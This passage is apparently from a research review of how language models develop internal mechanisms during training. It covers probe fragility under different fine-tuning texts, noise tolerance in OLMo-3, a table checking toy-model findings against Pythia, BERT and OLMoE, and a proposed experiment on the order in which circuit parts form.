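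Fragility distinguished models with nearly the same probe accuracy. Starting from the checkpoint at step 1,000, Reblitz-Richardson trained one copy on fables, one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on text by Darwin. Final probe accuracy was 74% or 75% in all three, but the copy trained on repeated statements was more fragile. Adjusting for scale removed about two-thirds of the difference. The adjusted values were 1.37 for the repeated statements and 1.75 and 1.87 for the other texts, where lower values mean greater fragility. The 95% confidence interval for the difference from the fables only just excluded zero. The texts also differed in length, so the result needs repeating before anyone attributes it to the kind of text.

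In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model, late layers again tolerated more noise than early ones, but average critical noise rose late in training, from 5.3 at step 353,000 to 6.2 at step 1.4 million, instead of falling. These figures are hard to interpret because they are not corrected for scale.

### Which toy-model findings hold up

Some findings from small models now have support in language models, while these studies did not test others:

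| Finding in small models | Evidence in language models |
|---|---|
| Internal structure can appear before the ability | three BERT runs; Pythia has too few early checkpoints to tell |
| A mechanism can change while accuracy stays stable | several tasks in Pythia, and induction in OLMoE |
| A circuit can shrink after the model learns the task | agreement in most Pythia runs |
| Changing attention during training affects later abilities | BERT |
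| The parts of a circuit form in a particular order | not tested closely |
| Weight matrices store their intended pairs before attention becomes sharp | not tested |
| Fixing one part at its ideal value makes the rest learn smoothly | not tested |

Yao and colleagues compare the shrinking agreement circuit to grokking, where a compact mechanism replaces memorization, but the resemblance is limited. In grokking, accuracy on new examples rises sharply during the cleanup phase, whereas median agreement accuracy in the smaller Pythia models fell from 97% to 92% between step 2,000 and the end of training. Weight decay causes the cleanup in grokking, but nobody has yet tested whether it also causes the agreement circuit to shrink.

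The order in which the parts form would be easier to test. Pythia learns agreement between steps 512 and 2,000, a period with only one public checkpoint in between. Researchers could retrain one of the smaller models, save it every few steps during that period, and score the subject neurons, attention heads and output neurons separately.
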